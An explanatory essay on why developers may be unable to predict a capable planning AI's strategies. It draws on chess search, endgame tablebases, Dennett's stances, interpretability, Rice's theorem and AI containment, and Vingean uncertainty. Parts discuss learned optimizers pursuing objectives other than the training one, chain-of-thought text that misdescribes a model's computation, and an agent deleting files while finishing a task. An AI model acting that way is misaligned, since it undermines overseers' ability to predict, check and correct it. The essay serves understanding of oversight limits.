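# Why developers may be unable to predict the strategies of a highly capable planning AI

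## What is a planning system, and what would count as predicting it?

A planning system, or planner, chooses its actions by comparing the futures they would probably lead to. A chess program that works through its possible moves and the opponent's replies is a planner, as is the route finder in a car. The language-model agents that companies now use to write software or do research are also planners, at least some of the time. A thermostat is not a planner, because it switches the heating on below a set temperature without forecasting what will happen in the room.

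Developers may have written every line of a planner's rules, or chosen the data and rewards used to train it, and still not know what it will do. Its actions depend on how it compares possible plans, and the developers normally have not made those comparisons themselves; if they had, they would have less need for the planner. A capable planner can therefore follow a strategy that its developers did not foresee, without malfunctioning or breaking any rule. How serious this limit is depends on the kind of planner and on what exactly the developers hoped to predict about it.

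### The parts of a planner

A planner needs a model of what its actions lead to, a way to score the results, and a way to compare possible futures.

A model, in the broad sense used here, is anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. This definition comes from *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). Some models give every possible result with its probability, while others produce only one sample result at a time. For a roll of a dozen dice, the first kind would give the probability of each possible sum, and the second would give the sum from one simulated roll.

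A planning system's model may be wrong, and this affects prediction even in simple systems. Sutton and Barto describe a small maze in which simulated agents learned a path around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter path on the right and left the old one open. Two of the three agents never switched. Their models contained no shortcut, so further planning only made them less likely to step to the right and find it. Someone who knew the maze perfectly and expected a good planner to take the shortest path would have predicted the wrong route for those two.

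The classic example of scoring comes from chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a formula that adds up the material on each side (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon offered the smaller coefficients as rough guesses. Chess programmers call such a formula an evaluation function, a term unrelated to "evaluation" in the sense of testing an AI system.

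The comparison is often a search, in which the system generates possible sequences of future actions and weighs them against each other. It then outputs an action for the present situation. The system's policy is the mapping from every situation it could meet to the action it would take, or to probabilities of actions. Every system that acts has a policy, including the thermostat, and looking at a policy does not reveal whether planning produced it. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, an agent that learned only from real steps took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal behaviour, while one that added 50 simulated steps to each real one took about three. By the end, the two agents were hard to tell apart by their routes.

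Sutton and Barto would count the simulated practice in that maze as planning, because they define planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. The narrower sense, which researchers call decision-time planning, covers only systems that compare possible futures when they choose. This sense matters most here because such a system's choice may not exist anywhere until the system computes it.

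### A worked example

In chess, a ply is one move by one player. A planner that looks two ply ahead considers its own move and then the opponent's reply. In this example, the planner can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The scores below show how good each outcome is for the planner.

| Planner's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
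| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent wants the planner's score to be low, so the planner credits each move with the lower of its two scores. Move A is then worth −5 and move B is worth 0, and the planner picks B. This is the minimax rule. In Shannon's notation, where P is the present position, M<sub>i</sub> a move, M<sub>ij</sub> a reply to it and f the evaluation function, the planner chooses the move that attains

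max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> f(M<sub>ij</sub> M<sub>i</sub> P).

In Shannon's example, the machine has three possible moves, and its opponent has three replies to each. The worst replies for the machine leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the first move. A deeper search looks more moves ahead, then works back from the final positions to the current one, taking the highest score on the machine's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

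If the −5 becomes +1, A's worst case rises to +1, which beats B's 0, and the planner picks A. The rule, the legal moves and the other three scores are unchanged. Someone who knew all of those but not the fourth score could not predict the move, because it depends on whether that score is above or below zero. Raising the +3 to +100 in the original table, however, would not have changed the planner's choice, since the opponent would never choose that reply. In general, one finds out by doing the calculation which distant values affect the choice.

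The planner's choice also depends on the rule it uses to compare moves. A planner that assumed friendly replies would have played A from the start to get the +3.

### What developers know about different planners

In Shannon's design, people write all three parts by hand. The developers can read the program's search rule and scoring formula and prove things about both, but they do not know what the search will return in positions that nobody has yet given it. Later systems learn some of the parts through training. MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, applies a search procedure that its developers programmed to a model of the game that the system learned. Its developers know how the search runs, but they know much less about the learned judgements that guide it.

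Other systems contain no search procedure written by a person. Developers set up an artificial neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, and a training process alters the weights until the outputs earn high reward. Such a network may still plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They would call the network a planner if it formed plans, it evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influenced its actions. They concluded from evidence inside the network that it met all three conditions, though nobody had programmed it to.

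*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities and scores them by an objective represented inside it. The paper argues that whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. Good play alone therefore doesn't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only the person who designed it did any searching.

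Hubinger and colleagues also separate the objective that developers train a system on from any objective that the trained system uses in its own search. Developers specify only the training objective. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward throughout training, but in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, they lead to different places. A developer who knows the training objective exactly and has watched the agent succeed every time still does not know which way it will go.

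The developers of a trained network have its code, its training objective and all its weights, but may be unable to say how it decides. The weights describe the network completely enough for anyone who has them to run it, but they don't explain its decisions. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the inside of a language model as "just a bunch of numbers".

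Unlike the Sokoban network, many language-model agents write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A language model is a network that developers train to continue text, and an agent is such a model in a loop that lets it run programs, open files or browse the web. The chain of thought may contain the agent's plan, such as to find the failing test, change a function and run the tests again. Developers of chess programs never got nearly this much in plain English, and it would be a mistake to ignore the chain of thought.

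But the text and the computation can differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers wrote that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". An agent's developers therefore have what the developers of a trained network have, plus a written record whose accuracy they must check case by case. They also seldom control what the agent will read during a task, and its next action may depend on that.

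### Four targets of prediction

People who ask whether developers can predict a planner may have any of four things in mind, and the answers come apart.

Predicting a planning system may mean predicting its *next action*, or what it will do in its current situation. If the program is deterministic, developers can do this by running a copy of it on the same situation. But the copy repeats the planner's computation, and developers must already know what the situation is.

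They may mean the *whole strategy*, which settles what the system will do in each situation that could arise. Shannon defined a chess strategy as a process for choosing a move in any given position. It is "pure" if the same position always yields the same move and "mixed" if the choice involves chance. One can know a strategy as a rule or as a table. Shannon's programmer knows the rule because he wrote it. The table would list a move for every possible position, and Shannon estimated that there were roughly 10<sup>43</sup> of them, far too many for anyone to read. When developers say that a system's strategy surprised them, they often knew the rule but had never seen the table's entry for that situation.

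The *outcome* is the result of the actions, such as who wins the game or whether the agent finishes the task. A club player facing a much stronger program can confidently predict a loss without knowing how it will happen. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. But an outcome forecast may leave out what a developer cares about. A developer who knows that an agent will get the software working cannot infer from that which files it will delete in the process.

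Finally, developers might try to predict whether a *property always holds*, such as "never makes an illegal move" or "never sends customer data outside the company". Because such a claim covers every situation, a single counterexample refutes it, and no number of correct forecasts of single actions can prove it.

Shannon's paper describes a chess player that shows how the four differ. It lists the legal moves in a position and picks one at random. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the best possible guess at the next action is right about one time in 30. The strategy, however, can be described in one sentence. The outcome against any competent opponent is nearly certain to be a loss. Shannon generally checkmated the random player in four or five moves, and put its chance of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at around 10<sup>−75</sup>. The player never makes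 an illegal move, because the program tests every move for legality before choosing one.

That last guarantee still holds if a search of any strength replaces the random choice. The filter does not depend on what the search prefers, so the developers can be sure, without predicting any move, that the program will never play an illegal one. This works because the rules of chess define "illegal" exactly and a short program can check it. "Harmful" has no such definition, which causes much of the difficulty with agents.

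### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, a person could trace the electrical input through to the printed move. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor". In practice, the stance is useful mainly for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine will not reply because somebody has unplugged it.

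To predict what something will do from the *design stance*, one ignores its physics and assumes it will function as designed. A typist knows that the bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, provided the typewriter works. Similarly, one can predict a computer's move by following its program's instructions. The prediction fails only if the machine malfunctions.

From the *intentional stance*, one treats the machine as a rational agent. One ascribes goals and information to it, works out the most reasonable action given those, and predicts that action. Dennett claimed that this method often works, and sometimes works when nothing else does, but not that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He wrote that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance. Shannon had anticipated this two decades earlier, remarking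 that a designer could in principle calculate the machine's every move but would need far too long to do it. These programs played weak chess by present standards, and people had written them by hand, so the difficulty did not come from the kind of opacity found in trained networks.

The intentional stance assumes both that the machine functions as designed and that the design is optimal, so that the machine will choose the most rational move. Rational here means only that the move best serves the machine's goals, given its constraints and its information, including any misinformation. The maze agents that ignored the shortcut did well enough by this standard, given their out-of-date models. To predict a machine's move, an observer therefore has to correctly identify the information it has as well as its goals.

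Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. The observer may not know the system's goals or what information it has, and the goals may not single out one best move. The design may have a weakness, which nobody can foresee by assuming that it has none. The observer may also be worse than the computer at finding the best move. This last problem is especially difficult for developers of highly capable systems because it gets worse as the system improves. If the machine's −5 in the table above looks like +1 to a weaker player, that player will confidently predict A, and the machine will play B. The player is right to assume that the machine is rational but still gets the move wrong. The assumption may still help predict the outcome, since even without knowing the moves, an observer can expect a rational and stronger player to win.

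Dennett argued that as an observer finds more imperfections in a system's rationality, intentional predictions become cumbersome and the observer returns to the design stance. This is reasonable for a typewriter or a hand-written program, but a trained network may have no design to consult, because nobody drew one up. Successful intentional predictions can't supply one either because, as Dennett pointed out, they neither confirm nor refute any particular picture of how the system works inside.

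### Interpretability and evaluation

Interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computation, to explain or predict what the network does. It could be described as an attempt to recover a design stance for systems that never had a design document. Researchers may train a probe, a small model that tries to read specific information from the network's internal activity. They may also change that activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step and had not just memorised the answer. The researchers also reported that their method captured only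 a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand what it captured for a prompt of some tens of words.

Evaluation means running a system on chosen situations and recording or scoring what it does. A developer might give an agent 500 programming tasks, or put it in a simulated office with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Evaluation is appealing largely because it requires no understanding of the system's internals. Of the four targets, it directly reveals only some entries of the policy, and the tester must infer the rest. An evaluation can refute a claim that the system never does X, but it cannot by itself prove the claim unless the tests cover every situation that could arise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations under risk assessment and places verification, "assessing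 if the system works as specified", separately in its chapter on how to build trustworthy systems. Verification in that sense requires a specification, which exists for a chess program's legal moves but would first have to be written for an agent with access to a company's email.

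## Why does knowing the program not tell its authors what it will do?

Early chess programmers had an exact specification of the game and could read every line of their own code, but they didn't have time to do the program's calculations themselves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, gives an idea of how much time they would have needed.

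### The cost of the calculation

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching, as the two-ply planner in the worked example does, but on a much larger scale. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. It scored positions with about 8,000 features, compared with a handful in Shannon's formula. In three minutes it could search about 12 ply deep without skipping any move just because it looked bad. It followed some lines much further, in extreme cases for 20 or more pairs of moves, according to Campbell in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*.

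At that rate, a three-minute search covers 126,000,000 × 180, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, positions. A person scoring one position a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 720 years to reproduce the search behind a single move. It would actually take longer, because no one could score a position on 8,000 features in one second.

A person predicting the move would not always have to do all of this. If the machine has only one legal move, anyone can say what it will play. Some of the work is also provably unnecessary. In the worked example, someone who had found that B is worth 0 and then saw the −5 under A could stop, because A's other score no longer matters. But Deep Blue skipped such lines too, so the positions it examined do not include them.

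A method that predicted Deep Blue's move exactly in every position, using a fraction of the computation, would itself have been an equally strong but faster chess program. Deep Blue's designers would have put it in the machine. Rough predictions can still take little computation, and a good player could probably have guessed many of the moves. But the machine was worth building in large part because it also found moves that a good player would not have guessed.

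The team learned a lot about its own machine by watching people play against it. Campbell recalled that grandmasters, Joel Benjamin in particular, acted as sparring partners and looked for weaknesses. The team then tried to describe each weakness and find a fix. He thought the match would most likely end in a draw, and still expected one going into the last game. Alan Turing had described much the same predicament in 1950, writing that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had not calculated enough to know what they would do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) opens with Turing's remark and goes on to claim a much deeper limit than lack of calculation.

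### Running a copy

Developers can predict exactly what a program will do by running a copy of it, without doing the calculations by hand, if the program is deterministic and they know the situation it will face. These conditions are easy to meet for a chess program but can be very hard to meet for an agent.

The copy must get the same inputs as the original. In chess, these are the position, a few facts about the earlier moves and perhaps the time left on the clock. A language-model agent's inputs include everything it reads while working, such as a web page that may be edited before the agent reaches it.

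The copy also needs comparable computing power. Deep Blue combined a supercomputer with specially made chess chips, so predicting its moves in time to use the predictions would have taken something close to a second Deep Blue. A copy on slower hardware would finish after the original had moved, and one on equal hardware would finish at the same time unless the developers started it early or delayed the original.

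Chance can also make a program hard to predict. Deep Blue divided its search among many processors working in parallel, and the same position did not always produce the same search, which its designers said made debugging harder. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. Developers who control the draw can repeat it. Otherwise, running a copy shows them only one of the things the original might do, and they must run many copies to estimate how likely each one is.

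The hardest condition to meet is having a model of an environment that responds. Suppose Deep Blue had been deterministic and its developers had a second one to run. One three-minute run would give its next move. To know the move after that for every legal reply by the opponent, they would need about 30 runs, which would take an hour and a half. The following move would take 900 runs, or 45 hours, the one after it 27,000 runs, or eight weeks, and the next more than four and a half years. They could save time by trying only the opponent's likely replies, but the forecast would then depend on their understanding of the opponent as well as the machine.

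An agent's environment includes people, other software and the contents of files. If developers let a copy of the agent act in the real world to get real responses, the action has already happened, so they have not predicted it. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point about any test for whether a program would harm people. Such a test has to simulate the program without affecting the outside world. But the simulation must then supply the environment's responses, and an agent's behaviour in a simulated office is evidence of what it will do in a real one only to the extent that the two offices are alike.

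### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Chess endings with few pieces remove the cost from the problem, because somebody has already paid it. An endgame tablebase is a stored list of every possible position with a given set of pieces, with the result under perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it. Programmers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from checkmate. As ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes the marking procedure, it goes roughly like this:

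1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, and find those in which the defender is already checkmated.
2. Mark "one" every position in which the attacker can give checkmate with the next move.
3. Mark "two" every position in which all the defender's legal moves lead to positions marked one.
4. Mark "three" every position in which the attacker can move to a position marked two.
5. Carry on in the same way, alternating between the sides, until no position gets a new mark.

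The marks count ply. A move that captures a piece leads to a smaller ending, which the programmers have already solved. Positions that never get a mark are not wins for the attacker. To play perfectly, the attacker always moves to the position with the lowest mark. The defender moves to a position without a mark if there is one, and otherwise to the position with the highest mark. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, marked the positions this way early on for king and queen against king and rook, an ending with 1.9 million legal positions.

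There is nothing mysterious in the method, and a student could program it. The results are another matter. ChessBase (2022) gives the longest forced wins found for each number of pieces, counting the kings:

| Pieces | Longest win found, in moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (queen against rook) | over 30 | checkmate |
| 5 | 115 | checkmate |
| 6 | 262 | checkmate |
| 7 | 549 | checkmate |
| 7 | 517 | conversion |
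| 8 (endings without pawns) | 584 | probably conversion |

Conversion means a capture or promotion that leaves a won position in the new ending. In the 549-move record, a pawn becomes a knight after six moves, and the difficult play comes later. Marc Bourzutschky, the physicist who found the 584-move win, prefers to count to conversion, which leaves out such preliminary moves, so his 584 is best compared with 517.

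Strong players cannot say what most of the moves in these wins are for. *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* (Silver, 2022) shows a position in which White has a rook against a bishop, and also a pawn two squares from promotion. The white king walks around behind the pawns and reaches the far side of the board after 129 moves, although one would expect White to try to get the pawn through. The king then walks back the way it came and on to the opposite wing, where threats of mate win the bishop. The whole sequence takes 273 moves.

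The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of the 262-move win that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. He estimated that he would never understand at least 1,000 of the 1,097 moves the two sides make in the 549-move win. He picked five positions from that win, about 100 moves apart, and they all looked equally far from a win. Krabbé asked whether it shouldn't at least be possible to put them in order if White is making steady progress.

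People have extracted some rules from smaller endings. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* tells how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world title, failed to beat the queen-against-rook database, then worked out a winning method while lying in bed that night. At breakfast he played flawlessly and beat the computer. Guy Haworth, who compiles the records for longer endings, has suggested that chess principles might explain those too. Krabbé thought this very doubtful, and it's hard to disagree after looking at the 273-move king march.

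The records are extreme cases that people found by looking for extremes. Ordinary endings are often easier. In the 1990 world championship match, Kasparov reached an eight-piece position against Anatoly Karpov that the tablebase confirms as a win, and he won it in under 40 moves without a tablebase, relying mostly on rules of thumb.

Chess tablebases show that a strategy can be fully known and still make no sense to experts. Anyone with the table can look up the next move and the outcome for every position in it. Nobody trained the table, and it has no hidden weights, so the difficulty seems to come from chess itself, where some winning lines have no short explanation, or at least none that anyone has found. Without one, people need the whole table to predict the play. A full set for seven pieces takes 18.4 terabytes, and Silver gives an expected size of more than 700 terabytes for eight.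 In 2022 the eight-piece set was still unfinished, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

One of Silver's examples also shows that an action can be easier to predict than the outcome. In a game from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black had a forced mate in 370 moves, starting with the only winning move. A strong engine, given a minute on a modern laptop and six-piece tablebases, picked that move but rated Black's position as only slightly better. Someone relying on the engine would have correctly predicted a perfect player's next move without realizing that Black had a forced win.

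### Understanding that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), accepted that people may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. But he argued that understanding might take longer than the machine takes to run, or longer than any given number of years, so criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

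Wiener argued against the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was a type of checkers program that IBM had developed. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. IBM's learning programs stopped playing from time to time, went through the record of past games and worked out which weights would best fit the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the factors and the learning rule but not the resulting weights.

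Wiener's conclusion that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers seems too strong for checkers. A programmer who loses to the program can still print out its weights and switch the machine off between moves. People also knew that the program's main weakness, a clumsy endgame, came from playing every stage of the game by the same strategy.

Wiener's argument is stronger where a machine acts before anyone can review what it is doing. Human control depends on feedback, and Wiener compared losing that feedback to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the limbs send no information about their position. Similarly, an off switch is little help to someone who does not know when to press it. In another of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning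 that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen even with a slow, simple factory, because the information reaches the owner too late.

A chess program has to wait for its opponent, which gives people time to think. A language-model agent may take many actions between human checks, and some of these, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Developers can make it wait for approval, but then they lose some of the speed they wanted from an agent. Wiener's limit therefore depends partly on how people choose to use a machine.

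### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Limits on computing power and time are practical, and faster computers ease them. Some writers claim there is also a mathematical limit that no computer could overcome, based on two theorems about programs in general.

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and run H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of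 artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel, and D to an author who looks up the entry and does the reverse.

Running the program settles whether it will stop only if it does stop. If it is still running after a year, it may stop tomorrow or never.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has a given semantic, non-trivial property. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the word "semantic" when they state the theorem, but the restriction is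 necessary because some non-trivial properties are decidable. For example, counting a program's lines is enough to decide whether it has fewer than 1,000.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that an answer to the new question would also answer the old one. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker that could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Given a program T and an input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and carries out some harmful act if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist. The argument also works if the new program prints a forbidden word instead of doing harm, and the general proof of Rice's theorem follows the same pattern.

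### What the theorems rule out

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They define containment as stopping the agent from acting whenever its action would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, where one of the researchers works, went further and reported that the team had shown control of such an AI "would not be possible".

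*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas developers want to know about one program or a few. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and engineers have proved that an operating system does what its specification requires. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

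This answers the press announcement but not quite the paper, which makes an extra assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. If so, looking at only one machine does not help, because even for a single program that runs whatever programs it receives, there is no general method for telling which inputs will make it halt.

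The dispute is therefore about whether a highly capable AI has to be like this. CSER answers that developers could design one not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It adds that an AI able to run any program need not do so unpredictably. A person with pencil and paper could also, in principle, carry out any program, but people mostly do things for reasons. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted systems would be useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that their theorem does not prove.

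Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the checker to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker that can return "not sure", and that blocks every program with that result, does not contradict either theorem. It will also block some harmless programs, and the practical question is how many. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero, and most engineers would be happy with that.

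*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour, and that powerful enough models will therefore be unpredictable. The theorems show that some questions about such a system have no general method of solution, but they do not show that the questions developers ask about its ordinary work are among them. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code. It deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so its conclusions do not necessarily apply to a system with fixed code and a limit on its running time.

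Melo and colleagues accept the theorems and propose designs that work within their limits. Developers would start from a small set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each proven to have the property by the way it was built. They also propose a filter, in which a judge program inspects each output and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock one. The filter generalises the legality test in a chess program and has the same weakness outside chess, since somebody must first write a judge that recognises harm.

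They also point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, developers could in principle check all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs, so the question is decidable. But for an input of 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, that means roughly 10<sup>301</sup> checks, which is far too many to carry out.

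A network is no longer guaranteed to stop when developers put it in a loop to make an agent. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, notes that even a plain language model isn't guaranteed to stop if it continues until it produces an end marker. Developers therefore cap the length of its output. The agent's loop needs its own cap, such as a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

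Guaranteed halting is not quite enough to make the question decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and prints a forbidden word if T has finished by then and "fine" if not. This program always stops. But it prints the forbidden word for some n exactly when T halts on I, so no general method can tell whether programs of this kind ever print it. The inputs must have a limit too, as they do in Melo and colleagues' fixed-size networks. With both limits the question becomes decidable, but the researchers stress that this does not make a system aligned or easy to check. They suggest aiming for something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, which a computer could check in two weeks at a billion billion cases a second.

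Strictly speaking, all real computers have such limits, because their memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2<sup>M</sup> states, so without outside input it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Melo and colleagues reply that checking it this way would take a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. That is a fair reply, but it is about how much computation the check needs. Deep Blue's searches always ended too, and there are only finitely many chess positions. The 720 years of hand calculation come from the amount of work and don't depend on Turing's or Rice's theorems.

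### Irreducibility and coarser predictions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is closer to the problem that Deep Blue's designers had. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as going through all of them. The motion of a clock's hour hand is reducible. A million divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so after a million hours the hand will be four hours further on. Irreducibility differs from undecidability because an irreducible process may well stop, and anyone with a fast enough computer can find out where, but only by running it.

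Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest, each step turns a row of black and white cells into a new row, and a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. Under rule 110, a cell becomes white if all three cells have the same colour or if only the left neighbour is black, and otherwise becomes black. Yet with a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation that a computer can. Knowing the whole rule does not provide a formula for the millionth row.

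Wolfram suggested that complex systems are hard to predict because of irreducible processes in nature. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld got around part of this difficulty by looking for a coarser description with its own rule, instead of predicting every cell of an automaton. They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single new cell. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that coarsening the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then coarsening its output. If the two results always agree, the new rule predicts the coarse pattern without the fine detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules even for automata thought to be irreducible, and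 under one of them rule 110 became simple and predictable.

Physics has long relied on similar forecasts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air molecules in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the pressure and temperature of the room are easy to forecast. Similarly, one can forecast that the stronger player will win without predicting the moves.

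However, coarse descriptions are not always useful. The blocks discard information that a developer may need, such as the fact that the agent deleted some files while finishing its task. Some coarse descriptions also have no simple rule, since, as Israeli and Goldenfeld say, a coarsened automaton may itself be irreducible.

Even a simple coarse rule may not save any work. Each position in a tablebase win can be reduced to a single number, the moves left until mate. Under perfect play this number falls by one every move, from 549 down to zero, so each value is easy to predict from the one before. But Krabbé could not tell the number from the board in any of his five positions, and would have needed the table to find it.

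## Does greater capability itself make a system unpredictable?

The amount of calculation required would hinder any predictor, even one who played better chess than the machine. Many writers on AI believe that a gap in ability is a separate obstacle. They argue that nobody can predict everything a more capable agent will do, because anyone who could would be equally capable. If they are right, developers lose some of their ability to predict a system whenever they make it better than themselves at something.

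### The story nobody could write

The idea comes from fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, planned a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines minds greater than their own has this problem. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applies the idea to history. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

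Fiction writers can get around the problem by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once. A predictor with plenty of time has the same advantage over a system that must act quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Vinge's remark into a claim about prediction in a series of blog essays in October 2008. One of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, uses the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player who tries to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move he can see himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it predicts that Kasparov will win.

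Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict each turn but is confident enough of arriving to have booked a flight. That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get there, drives well enough and knows the roads. A passenger who was wrong about where the friend was going would be just as confident, but would miss the flight.

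*Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a reference website that covered AI alignment, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Suppose a club chess player could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's move in every position. He could then play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. Since he can't play that well, he can't predict every move.

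A player as strong as Deep Blue may still fail to predict its moves, because two equally strong players can prefer different good moves. Yudkowsky also noted that predicting an opponent exactly requires foreseeing the opponent's mistakes, which depends more on psychology than on chess skill. Even a grandmaster can't reliably foresee a beginner's mistakes.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects much better results from Deep Blue.

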